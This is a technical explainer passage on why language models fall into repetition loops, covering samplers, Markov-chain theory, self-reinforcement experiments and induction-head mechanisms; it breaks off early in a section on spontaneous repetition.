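# Absorbing sequences in language models: how a repeated pattern takes over generation

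## How a language model writes, and what it means for a pattern to be absorbing

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives each possible next piece a probability. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers. To produce a longer text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process on the lengthened text. What the model has already written therefore affects what it writes next. The tokens on which a prediction depends, whether a user typed them or the model produced them, are called the context.

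This feedback can cause a well-known failure. A phrase comes up two or three times, each copy in the context makes another more likely, and soon the output consists of little else. An absorbing sequence is a pattern of this kind. Once it has repeated in the context, its continuation has a probability so near one that generation rarely leaves it. The word "absorbing" comes from the mathematics of Markov chains, where it has an exact meaning. Language models fit that meaning only approximately, and how closely depends on the rule for picking tokens and on what happens when the context fills up.

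### Picking a token

In *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models*, Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) describe the cycle by which a language model generates text. The model receives the user's text after a beginning-of-text marker and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then draws one token. If it draws the end-of-text marker, it stops and returns the text; otherwise, it appends the token and repeats the cycle. It also stops at a maximum length, which developers set partly to guard against infinite loops. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that no step in this cycle checks whole paragraphs for repetition.

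Within each round, the network first computes a logit for every token, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature magnifies the differences, which makes the most likely token even more likely, and raising it shrinks them.

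The sampler is the rule that then picks a token. Suppose the text so far runs "the dog and the dog and the", and the vocabulary has only four tokens. With invented logits, the common samplers give these chances, in per cent:

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Greedy | Top-p (0.9) | Min-p (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.00 | 80 | 97.3 | 54.6 | 100 | 87.0 | 82.5 |
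| cat | 3.10 | 12 | 2.2 | 21.2 | 0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| man | 2.23 | 5 | 0.4 | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| moon | 1.72 | 3 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns start from the probabilities at T = 1. Pure sampling would draw from those probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and temperature sampling approaches the same choice as T approaches zero.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. The method ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total reaches p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With p at 0.9, "dog" alone is not enough at 80 per cent, but "dog" and "cat" together reach 92, so the method keeps those two and discards the rest. Discarding improbable tokens matters because a real vocabulary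 has tens of thousands of them. Each is a poor continuation, but together they hold enough probability that pure sampling keeps picking them, and in the paper's experiments this made GPT-2's text drift into gibberish.

Min-p sampling, as described in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), multiplies the highest probability by a base value, usually between 0.05 and 0.1, and drops every token below the result. In the table the threshold is 0.05 × 80 = 4 per cent, so "man" stays and "moon" is dropped. The threshold rises with the model's confidence. In one of the paper's examples, a definition of a rainbow breaks off after "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent. Raising the temperature to 3 cuts this to 34.4 per cent. Top-p then raises it only to 38.2 per cent, while min-p raises it to 80.9 per cent and leaves "sunlight" as the only alternative.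 This is good for a definition, but inside a loop, where the model is also very confident, the same rule removes alternatives that might have ended the loop.

The order in which software applies temperature and truncation can determine whether a loop is able to end. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, note that llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, truncates first by default, while the transformers library applies temperature first. With T = 0.5 and top-p at 0.9, applying temperature first raises "dog" in the table to 97.3 per cent, which fills the quota alone and makes it the only candidate. If truncation comes first, "cat" survives, and temperature then cuts its chance to about 2 per cent. That chance recurs with each repetition, so the loop will almost certainly end within a few hundred repetitions, whereas it can't end when "dog" is the only candidate.

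### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state, where the probability of each move depends only on the present state. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* illustrates the idea with a drunkard on a street with five corners. At each of the three inner corners, he goes left or right with equal probability. His home is at one end and a bar is at the other, and he stays at whichever he reaches first. Home and the bar are absorbing states because the probability of remaining there is exactly 1. Starting from the middle corner, he takes four steps on average to reach one of them.

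*Introduction to Markov Chains* (Border, 2020) defines a closed class as a set of states that all lead to one another and to nothing outside the set. An absorbing state is a closed class with one member. A periodic orbit is a closed class in which the process visits the states in a fixed order and then starts over. Writers on language models also use "absorbing class" for any set of states that the process doesn't leave.

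Language models have one absorbing state by design, the end-of-text marker. Because nothing follows it, Bradley and Vigneaux treat it as absorbing in the strict sense when they describe the simplest kind of model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. A repetition loop is a problem because it keeps the model from reaching that marker.

In larger models, the next token depends on far more than the last one, so the tokens themselves don't form a Markov chain. Border gives the standard solution, which is to treat the last k states as a single state if the next step depends on all of them. For a model with a fixed window, that single state is everything in the window.

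In the LessWrong post *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) called each possible filling of GPT-3's 2,048-token window a page-state. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^9628 page-states. Each step of generation adds a token to the end of the page and deletes the first one, so each page-state has at most 50,257 successors. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) later gave a formal version, which also covers the stage before the window is full.

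### Zeros, dogs and random bits

When 2,048 zeros fill the model's context window, nearly all the probability for the next token goes to another zero. The program appends that zero and deletes one from the front, which leaves the window unchanged. Since the model's input is the same, the probabilities are too, and a different token is no more likely after 5,000 zeros than when the window first filled. A commenter, Robert_AIZI, pointed out that GPT's tokenizer can pack sixteen zeros into one token, so the string Nardo printed wouldn't fill the window. The argument works just as well with any single token repeated 2,048 times.

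A page full of "the dog and the dog and the dog and" begins with "dog" after one step, begins with "and" after two, and is back to the original page after three. The process cycles through these three pages in a periodic orbit instead of staying on one. The span that repeats is the loop unit, and the orbit has as many pages as the loop unit has tokens. For the page of zeros, both numbers are one.

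Nardo's remaining example is an absorbing class that never settles into a cycle. If the page is a random string of the tokens "0" and "1", the model gives each token about half the probability, so the new page is also a random string of zeros and ones. The exact string keeps changing, but generation stays among such strings.

Mikhail Samin objected to this case in the comments. He argued that random bits will sometimes look slightly less than random, and that the model will extend the regularity until the page is full of patterns. He also argued that fair coin flips must at some point produce a page of zeros, after which the model would surely stop giving even odds. Nardo answered that order disappears more easily than it emerges. The page of zeros matters little in practice, since a fair coin would need roughly 2^2048 attempts to produce one. Samin's worry about small regularities is harder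 to dismiss. Nardo's answer is true of a coin, but a model need not keep giving even odds after a streak, and repetition tends to make further repetition more likely.

The definition of an absorbing class is also permissive. The set of all pages trivially qualifies, and the set of pages that continue "2 4 8 16 32", which some readers would find interesting, may qualify too. Nardo used the term "mode collapse" for the dull cases and accepted that which cases are dull is subjective.

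### How strictly to take the word

Nardo's definitions all count a page as absorbing if the chance of staying on it is close to 1. Small chances of leaving add up, so this does not imply, as Nardo inferred, that generation is unlikely ever to leave. If the chance of staying is 99.9 per cent at each token, the chance of staying for 2,048 tokens is only 13 per cent. At 99.9999 per cent per token, it is 99.8 per cent. Calling a page "near-absorbing" therefore means little without specifying the length of the text.

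Tomek Korbak, an AI safety researcher, went further in a comment, saying that a softmax-based model has no strictly absorbing states at all. The exponential function is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd the continuation. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) makes the same observation about the softmax. Nardo replied that a temperature of zero would give exactly absorbing states. Both are right, since Korbak was describing the model alone and Nardo the model together with a sampler. Top-p and min-p can also create absorbing states, even at ordinary temperatures, because they set some probabilities to exactly zero. Chen and Wang prove that sampling with only a temperature above zero always leaves some chance of leaving a loop, whereas top-p removes that chance at any step where the probability of the loop's next token reaches the threshold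 by itself.

Zekri and colleagues prove Korbak's remark for a fixed window and a positive temperature without truncation. Any full page can become any other full page with positive probability, so the full pages form one large class with no smaller trap inside it. Generation therefore eventually leaves every loop and stops depending on its prompt, but this can take a long time. They trained a tiny GPT-like model on a string of 40 binary digits, with a window of three, which gives 14 possible states. This chain settled into its long-run behaviour after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not done so after a million.

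This assumes that the oldest tokens are dropped as new ones are added, and in many systems they aren't. According to OpenAI's library documentation, an over-long input produces an error by default, and a developer has to choose the setting that drops the oldest items. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes tokens as accumulating over a conversation, with a rolling window as an option for chat interfaces. In a comment on Nardo's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that deletion mattered much once windows had reached 32,000 tokens, and Nardo was inclined to defer to him. Robert_AIZI added that when a program does delete tokens, it may well keep a fixed opening, such as the operator's instructions, and which pages are stable then depends on that opening.

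If nothing leaves the context, the state is the entire text so far. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, concludes that the chain never returns to an earlier state and that claims about loops concern only the most recent tokens. The context before the 5,000th zero is longer than the context before the 2,000th, and a model could in principle respond to the count. The argument from the frozen page therefore no longer shows that a loop must continue. Whether the loop continues depends on how the probability of the next copy changes as the number of copies increases, which researchers have to measure.

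A growing context also removes the guarantee that a loop will end at positive temperature. Chen and Wang show that the outcome depends on how fast the chance of escape shrinks. If the chance of leaving during the j-th repetition is 1/j, counting from the second, the loop is certain to end, although it may take very long. If the chance is 1/j², the loop has a one-in-two chance of going on forever, even though the chance of leaving is never zero. Real generations have a length limit, so none can go on forever, but a shrinking chance of escape matters just as much when the limit is a few thousand tokens.

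"Absorbing sequence" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. Most papers use "repetition loop", which means that the model repeats the same span of tokens word for word. Holtzman and colleagues call the failure "degeneration", a word that also covers bland and incoherent text. Farid calls a loop an "attractor", and Chen and Wang call it a "lock" when the sampler leaves the loop's next token as the only choice. The closest term is "absorbing-like loops", from the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026). "Absorbing sequence" is broader than "repetition loop" because it also covers patterns that persist without exact copying, such as a format or a recurring kind of mistake.

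Raschka illustrates how a pattern takes hold with a model that has written "The main reason is" twice. Both copies are now in the context for the next prediction, which may make another copy even more probable, and greedy decoding chooses that copy once it is the most probable continuation. Holtzman and colleagues give a real example, in which GPT-2 continued the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They used beam search, which carries several candidate texts forward and keeps the most probable ones. In the continuation, the study came from researchers at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, and the university's full name appears again a few words later. The model then opened a bracket, wrote the university's abbreviation and a slash, and repeated the full name three more times, each time followed by a slash. The printed sample ends partway through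 a fourth repetition.

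## Why each repetition makes the next one more likely

Each copy of a phrase raises the probability of another, an effect that researchers call self-reinforcement. Real loops therefore last much longer than they would if the probability stayed the same. At a fixed probability of one half, for example, a run of ten more copies would occur about once in a thousand attempts.

Holtzman and colleagues gave early examples of repetition making further repetition more likely, which they described as a positive feedback loop. Their samples also showed that some randomness doesn't reliably prevent repetition. Top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, became repetitive again when they lowered the temperature to 0.7. But these were individual cases, without statistics over many sentences, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning to Break the Loop*.

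### A model that looks one word back

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020), the first mathematical account of the problem, does not model this feedback. It studies a Markov chain whose states are single words, so the probability of the next word depends only on the current one. These probabilities form a table B, whose entry for words i and j is the probability that j follows i. The table excludes the end-of-text marker.

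A loop, in their sense, is any stretch of text that begins and ends with the same word. A repetition needs two identical loops in a row, as in "I like it but I like it but". To put a number on how readily this happens, they count paths. Suppose that the vocabulary has n words and that each word has m possible successors on average. After k steps there are mᵏ paths from any starting word, and roughly one in n of them leads back to it. The diagonal entry of Bᵏ gives the total probability of being back at the start, so dividing it by the number of returning paths gives the average probability of one particular loop. A repetition takes the same loop twice, so they square that figure. They then add up over all paths and loop lengths, average over the starting words, and replace one term with a simpler upper bound. The result is what they call the average repetition probability:

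R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ

Here k runs from 1 upwards, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If a vocabulary has ten words and all ten are always equally likely to come next, R is 1/9. Under greedy decoding each word has a single successor, so m is 1 and the sum can grow without limit, which fits how often greedy decoding loops.

They use this formula to derive upper bounds that are easier to interpret. One bound becomes looser when a word has high inflow, meaning that the probabilities of other words leading to it have a large sum. Generation keeps returning to such a word, and each return can restart the same loop. Fu and colleagues argue that high-inflow words cause repetition and that merely frequent words don't. When they merged high-inflow pairs into single vocabulary items, their translation systems and language models repeated themselves less, which supports the theory.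 But an upper bound only limits how much repetition there can be, so it doesn't show that a high-inflow word must produce any.

The squaring step doesn't match real loops because it gives the second lap the same probability as the first. A generator that sees only the previous word would give the hundredth lap that probability too, because it can't distinguish the hundredth "but" from the first. Such a generator also can't produce some ordinary loops. Xu and colleagues show a greedy continuation that repeats "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." In that sentence "the" is followed once by "southern" and once by "northern", but a greedy generator that looked only at "the" would have to choose the same next word both times.

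Fu and colleagues extend their result to generators that use more of the earlier text. They let the table change at every step by adding a small random disturbance to each entry, and prove that R then probably stays close to its old value. The disturbances must be independent, average out to zero and have a variance below 1/n. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the variance limit keeps a typical disturbance below half a percentage point. Self-reinforcement breaks all three conditions, since the changes are large, depend on what the model has already written, and mostly shift the probabilities of the loop's words in the same direction. High inflow may help to explain how generation enters a loop, but the loop strengthens only if the model responds to the earlier copies.

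### Repeating a sentence by hand

Xu and colleagues measured how a model responds to repetition by putting repeated sentences in its input. For example, comparing the probability the model gives "oranges" after "I love" with the probability it gives "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" shows the effect of one earlier copy. Adding more copies shows how the effect grows.

The researchers repeated each of 3,000 sentences up to 100 times. A third of the sentences came from Wikipedia articles, a third came from books, and a third were strings of tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The model was a 750-million-parameter network that the researchers had trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia.

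Measuring the probabilities in a model's own loops is difficult because a model doesn't always loop, and when it does, stray symbols and small changes often appear between the copies, so the positions no longer line up. Xu and colleagues also wanted to know whether the effect was limited to sentences that a model writes itself, so they needed to test sentences from elsewhere.

For each repetition they computed three quantities:

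- The average token probability is the mean probability that the model gives to the tokens of the sentence.
- The rate of increase is the share of tokens whose probability is higher than it was when the sentence first appeared.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice at their position.

The winner rate is most relevant to greedy decoding, which stays in a loop only as long as each token of the loop is the model's most likely next token.

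A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens in all three collections, so the preference for repeating appears before a loop has formed. With more copies, all three quantities rose almost without a dip and then levelled off. In one printed example, "She is named a proxy general under Gaara", the probability of "general" climbs and then settles. The same happens to "rounds" in a string of random words, though more slowly and to a lower level.

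Sentences with a higher initial probability gained more from repetition, with curves that rose faster and ended higher. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, the more probable groups again reached higher average probabilities and winner rates. Greedy decoding and beam search favor probable text, so they produce the sentences that repetition strengthens most. High initial probability may not itself be the cause, since more probable sentences also tend to use more common words and simpler constructions.

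The effect also appeared when the model had produced the loop itself. In the South Crater text, the probability of "located" rose with almost every copy. People hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. Such repeats make up 0.02 per cent of sentences in Wikitext-103, so the model hadn't learned to repeat sentences by imitating long runs of identical ones.

An earlier study by He and colleagues seems to conflict with this, since it found that a language model could write good text even after a repetitive opening. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how tokens were picked. The earlier study used pure sampling, where one unexpected word makes the current sentence differ from the copies before it. The earlier copies then no longer share its beginning, so they have much less influence on what comes next.

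The average token probability can be a misleading measure of how firmly a loop holds, because the small chances of leaving it at each token add up. If each of a sentence's 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the chance of completing the sentence is only 12 per cent. A single low-probability token can matter more than the average. The study also used only one fairly small model, trained on a narrow range of text, and for several years it wasn't clear how far its curves applied to the chat models that people use.

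### Up to two hundred copies

Chen and Wang repeated the measurement in 2026 on eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. All had been instruction-tuned, which means trained further to follow requests. They took 150 English and 150 Chinese sentences from Wikipedia and repeated each up to 200 times. Like Xu and colleagues, they used teacher forcing, which means they fed the model a fixed text and recorded the probability it assigned to each token, instead of letting it generate text.

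They report the result as log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability of the loop's next token, because probabilities close to one are hard to tell apart on a graph. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks flat, although the chance of a different token falls by a factor of ten. In log-odds, the same rise goes from 4.6 to 6.9.

For each model they took the median over the tokens of a sentence and then the median over sentences. The curves climb steeply over the first few copies, and in every model the median token was already above 0.95 after one copy. Most curves then keep rising slowly up to 200 copies, where they end between about 6 (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters) and 18 (Gemma 2 with 9 billion). At 6, a different token has a chance of about 1 in 400, and at 18 about 1 in 66 million. Some of the ceiling that Xu and colleagues saw may therefore be an effect of the scale. Three of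 the eleven curves dip by up to 0.6 at some point after 60 to 110 copies. The right-hand ends of the curves come from fewer and shorter sentences, because 200 copies of a long sentence don't fit into every model's context.

The median token's probability overstates how likely the model is to repeat the whole sentence. Chen and Wang also counted how many copies it takes until every token in the sentence has a probability of at least 0.9. It took between 5 and 71 copies, depending on the model, for half of the sentences to reach that point. From then on, top-p sampling at 0.9 can't leave the loop.

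The chance of leaving the loop at any point during one repetition follows the same pattern. After 200 copies, its median under pure sampling was about 1 in 10 for the 3-billion Llama model and about 1 in 6,300 for the 8-billion Qwen3 model. The Llama figure is much higher than the 1 in 400 chance of leaving at its median token because a sentence has many tokens where the model can leave the loop, and at a few of them the repeated token stays much less likely than at the rest. Although Gemma 2 has the highest curve for the median token, Qwen3 leaves the loop least often.

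Size alone doesn't explain these differences. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, have the lowest curves, below those of several smaller models from other families. All eleven curves have the same shape, so self-reinforcement is probably not limited to older or poorly trained systems. Chen and Wang note the usual explanation, that attention heads called induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

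### One shared word is enough

The effect doesn't depend on repeating whole sentences. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters several copies of "Answer is A", and the probability it assigned to "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They found strong reinforcement in all eleven LLaMA and OPT models they tested, which ranged from 125 million to 65 billion parameters.

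Strings of random tokens also reached probabilities near one, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for them. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and far more training text explain the difference. Training text looks like the better explanation, because their smallest model is smaller than the one Xu and colleagues used and still showed strong reinforcement.

They then kept a few tokens in place in each copy of a sentence and replaced all the others with random ones, drawn afresh every time. A simplified example is: "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". Even a single shared token became more probable from copy to copy. With two shared tokens, the presence of the earlier one raised the probability of the later one. When the two were adjacent, the later one's probability rose from near 0 to about 0.4 within a few copies. When other tokens separated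 them, it rose to about 0.2, and the number of tokens in between made little difference.

Yan and colleagues call this token co-occurrence reinforcement. It explains why longer spans are more likely to keep repeating, since each additional shared token makes all the tokens after it more likely. A verbatim loop is the extreme case because every token is shared, so all the earlier words in a long sentence reinforce the last one. But passages in the context that share only a few words at fixed places also make those words more likely in the next passage, even when everything else differs.

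This is useful when a user gives a model worked examples to follow, a technique called in-context learning. The repeated format of the examples leads the model to answer with a letter instead of a sentence. But the same connections can also make the model favour an answer just because the examples repeat it. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA with 65 billion parameters five multiple-choice examples before each test question. They reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was D, which kept the examples valid. On test questions whose answer was D, accuracy rose from 60 per cent with ordinary examples to 77 per cent, while on the other questions it fell from 64 to 58 per cent.

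Learning such connections helps a model predict human writing. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. They also trained small models with the words that were about to recur hidden, and these models predicted the rest of the text less well than models trained with the same number of random words hidden. Consecutive copies of a sentence are rare in training text, but recurring words are very common, so a model could learn the pattern from words and generalise it to sentences. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetitive output. They interpret the remedies aimed at high-inflow words and at self-reinforcement as different ways of penalising repetition in that data.

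Work on contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to give higher probability to whatever has appeared in its context, relevant or not, shows most clearly how little repetition it takes. Niu and colleagues described the effect for single tokens in 2025. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended it to sentences and tested 26 models from seven families. A typical context reads "Paris is part of France", followed by the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" Liu and Chu measured how probable the Paris sentence was as a reply, with and without its earlier appearance, and averaged the change in log-probability over its tokens.

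One earlier mention raised this average by about 2.0 across the six models with a combined figure. Each token of the sentence became, on average, roughly seven and a half times as probable, even though the sentence doesn't answer the question. False sentences such as "Tokyo is part of France" also became more probable.

The context also changed what the models wrote when they answered freely. Across the six models, accuracy fell from 74 to 56 per cent after a true sentence about another subject, and to 47 per cent after a false sentence about the subject of the question. Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning fell from 79 to 22 per cent after a false sentence. Instruction tuning reduced these losses by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the model family.

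Liu and Chu found that entrainment mostly weakens as models grow. In a test with statements of opinion, it fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Yan and colleagues, however, had reported stronger reinforcement in larger models. The studies measured different things: Liu and Chu looked at the gain from a single mention where copying is a poor reply, while Yan and colleagues looked at the probability reached after up to 20 copies, where another copy is the obvious continuation. A larger model could well be better at both ignoring a stray sentence and recognising a pattern. The exception in Liu and Chu's data was false sentences, whose pull grew slightly with model size. Larger models also gave a bigger boost to sentences that had not appeared in the context but resembled it in topic or style, so less copying of exact words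 need not mean less influence from the context.

### When more repetition stops helping

Adding more copies may not push every probability to one. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. They gave a model a question, then the same asserted answer repeated up to 1,000 times, then a cue to answer. Some answers flipped to the asserted one almost at once, and some only after many repetitions. In other cases, the assertion had an early effect that soon stopped growing, or never changed the answer.

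The logit gap is the logit of the asserted answer minus the logit of the answer that the model gives without any assertion. The asserted answer overtakes the original when the gap turns positive. The main theorem is that the gap approaches a finite limit as the number of copies of the assertion grows. If that limit is negative, then beyond some point further repetition cannot make the asserted answer overtake the original.

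At each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, with weights that sum to one. Each repetition makes the next more likely because the identical copies take a larger share of this average. Once they have nearly all of it, more copies change little. A copy's weight also depends on how far back it is. The theorem covers models with rotary position embedding, a common method that uses rotations to make attention scores depend on distance. As the distance grows, the scores fluctuate within fixed bounds and their long-run average approaches a fixed value. Hu and colleagues prove this for the first layer, show that the next layer receives almost identical inputs from the later copies, and repeat the argument layer by layer up to the output. They assume an unlimited context window and bounded internal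 values.

In a verbatim loop, the unfinished current copy acts as the cue, so the theorem also applies to loops. If the scores for the next token approach finite limits, the chance of leaving during one repetition approaches a fixed number above zero. Under pure sampling, every loop would then end eventually. This is compatible with curves that are still rising at 200 copies, because they may level off only after many more copies. The chance of leaving may also be too small to make an exit likely in a text of realistic length.

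Experiments on six models with up to 7 billion parameters broadly support levelling off. After 1,000 copies, the contributions of 87 to 100 per cent of layers had settled by the loosest of three criteria, but only 34 to 95 per cent by the strictest. Hu and colleagues also estimated the limit for each question and used its sign to predict whether the answer would change. Averaged over the models, these predictions were right in about 80 to 86 per cent of cases. In the smallest model, however, accuracy for changes from a wrong answer to a right one rose from 64 per cent at 750 copies to 99 per cent at 1,000, which suggests that not everything had settled. The estimates also reuse the model's internal values from a run with the same number of copies, so they are a weaker test than a forecast from ten copies would have been.

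The claim about unlimited repetition goes beyond what these experiments can show. Hu and colleagues describe the limits as dependent on the question. But under their own assumptions, the question is a fixed number of tokens in an ever longer context, so its share of the attention must shrink towards zero as the copies' share grows towards one. In the strict limit, two different questions followed by the same assertion and the same cue would produce the same probabilities. An answer that has not changed after 1,000 copies may therefore still depend on the question, and could change with more copies. This does not affect the finding that repetition often fails at 1,000 copies, and few real contexts contain more.

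That finding is about answers to questions, though, so loops can still be strong. In that setting, a cue to answer the question follows the assertions, and the model's knowledge competes with the repeated text. A loop has no question to answer, and its last few tokens begin a sentence that the context has already completed the same way many times. Chen and Wang measured odds of millions to one in this situation.

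## What happens inside the network

To repeat a sentence word for word, a network has to find the earlier copies in its context, which it does with attention. Each attention head computes its own weighted average of information from the text so far and adds the result to the vector, or list of numbers, that represents the current position. Later layers can then use that information. Each layer contains many heads, followed by a block of neurons, simple units that process each position separately.

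### The induction circuit

Two attention heads in different layers are enough to continue a repeated pattern, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with the string A B C A B, where each letter is a token and the expected continuation is C:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at C now also contains a trace of B.
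2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the final B with these traces. The position of C matches, so it receives most of the head's attention.
3. The induction head copies C from that position, which raises the logit of C as the next token.

After the program appends C, the same steps at the new last position lead to A, and then to B, so the circuit can reproduce a long passage even though it predicts only one token at a time. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours continuing with "sat on the mat".

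A one-layer network can't do this because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head from an earlier layer. The copying rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, which fits the finding that repetition reinforces even random strings. Olsson and colleagues use repeated random strings to identify induction heads, since only the earlier copy helps predict such a string.

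Each further copy gives the induction head another matching position. Attention weights come from a softmax, so a position that scores 3 points above the others gets about 20 times the weight of each of them. As an invented example, suppose 100 tokens of ordinary text come before a loop unit of ten tokens. With one copy in the context, the single matching position gets 16 per cent of the head's attention. With five copies, the matching positions together get 41 per cent, and with twenty copies, 59 per cent. Each copy also adds nine tokens that don't match, so the total never exceeds 69 per cent. This is a simple case of the levelling off that Hu and colleagues proved.

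Not all real heads behave like this. Saanum (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer. One head spread its attention about equally over all the copies, as in the example, while another attended more to the most recent copy, so the older ones would add little. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured attention in the last layer of four models. In three of them, the total attention to a block of repeated words grew with every increase in the number of copies, and in the fourth it hardly changed. But at a position away from the block, extra copies first raised the probability of the repeated word and then lowered it, so more attention doesn't always mean more copying.

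The evidence for the circuit is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they switched off attention heads. In every model with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the model also became much better at using its context. They showed that the heads cause most of this improvement in small networks without neurons, but they describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the mechanism becomes more complex as networks gain layers and neurons.

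Training determines how strongly a model copies. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* examined models whose training gave them no incentive to copy in this way. On 1,000 repeated strings of random tokens, their accuracy was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's in one version of the training and 89 per cent lower in another. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads, and Aoyama and Wilcox found in 2026 that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the data determines whether these heads form. Induction heads may therefore partly explain the correlation that Li and colleagues found between repetitive data and repetitive output.

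### Repetition on request

Induction heads can copy text, but that alone does not show that they cause models to get stuck. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that they do, because during repetition these heads come to dominate the output and drown out the other heads, a condition the paper calls toxicity.

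Researchers asked five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a token a given number of times, from 2 to 512. For counts above 8, the researchers wrote the first eight copies into the answer themselves. The models usually produced more copies than requested, and the excess grew suddenly beyond a certain count. Common words and numbers led to long runs more easily than rare tokens, which the models often stopped repeating too soon.

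Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had not simply lost count, because most errors were answers with too many copies. But losing count would also produce mostly long answers, since a model that has lost count has no cue for stopping and each copy makes another more likely.

To find the induction heads, they used activation patching, which transfers part of a network's activity from one run to another. They first ran the model on a random string in which copying an earlier token gives the right answer. They then replaced that earlier token, so that copying no longer worked, and ran the model again. Finally, they repeated this second run many times, each time inserting the activity of one head from the first run. The importance of a head is the share of the lost logit that it restores:

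I = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

All three terms are logits of the right answer, with "clean" referring to the run before the replacement and "corrupted" to the run after it. Wang and colleagues classed the top 2 per cent of heads as induction heads and set the threshold for toxicity at a toxicity ratio of 0.65. This ratio is the induction heads' share of the total importance of all heads, calculated from absolute values.

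In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the ratio rose sharply while the model carried out a request for 512 copies, and it stayed fairly low on two sets of exam questions. Entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the vocabulary, fell more than five times as fast above the threshold as when the ratio was below 0.5. The mathematical part of the argument is weaker. Wang and colleagues give only an informal proof that toxicity sustains itself, and they derive a minimum fall in entropy at every toxic step. That minimum can't hold for long because entropy can't go below zero.

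They also tested causation more directly by reducing the induction heads' influence. They divided the heads' output by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far, so that after 512 tokens the heads had about a sixth of their normal strength. With this change, the model stopped after about 119 copies when asked for 512. When they instead halved the heads' output throughout, the run continued to the length limit.

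Wang and colleagues write that the adjusted model follows requested counts accurately up to 512, but 119 copies is less than a quarter of what they requested. The heads clearly help keep the run going, but weakening them seems to end it by making the model worse at copying rather than by giving it better control over when to stop.

A larger problem is that the prompts demanded repetition. Wang and colleagues selected heads that copy, then found that these heads matter in a copying task. We would expect that result even if the heads played no part in ordinary loops. They acknowledge that their synthetic tasks may not reflect natural repetition.

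### Loops that nobody asked for

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, directly compared requested and spontaneous repetition in three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model was given the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and continued them with greedy decoding, it fell into a loop in 82.5 per cent of cases. On smaller samples, the rate was 98.9 per cent for the smallest model and 83.1 per cent for the largest.

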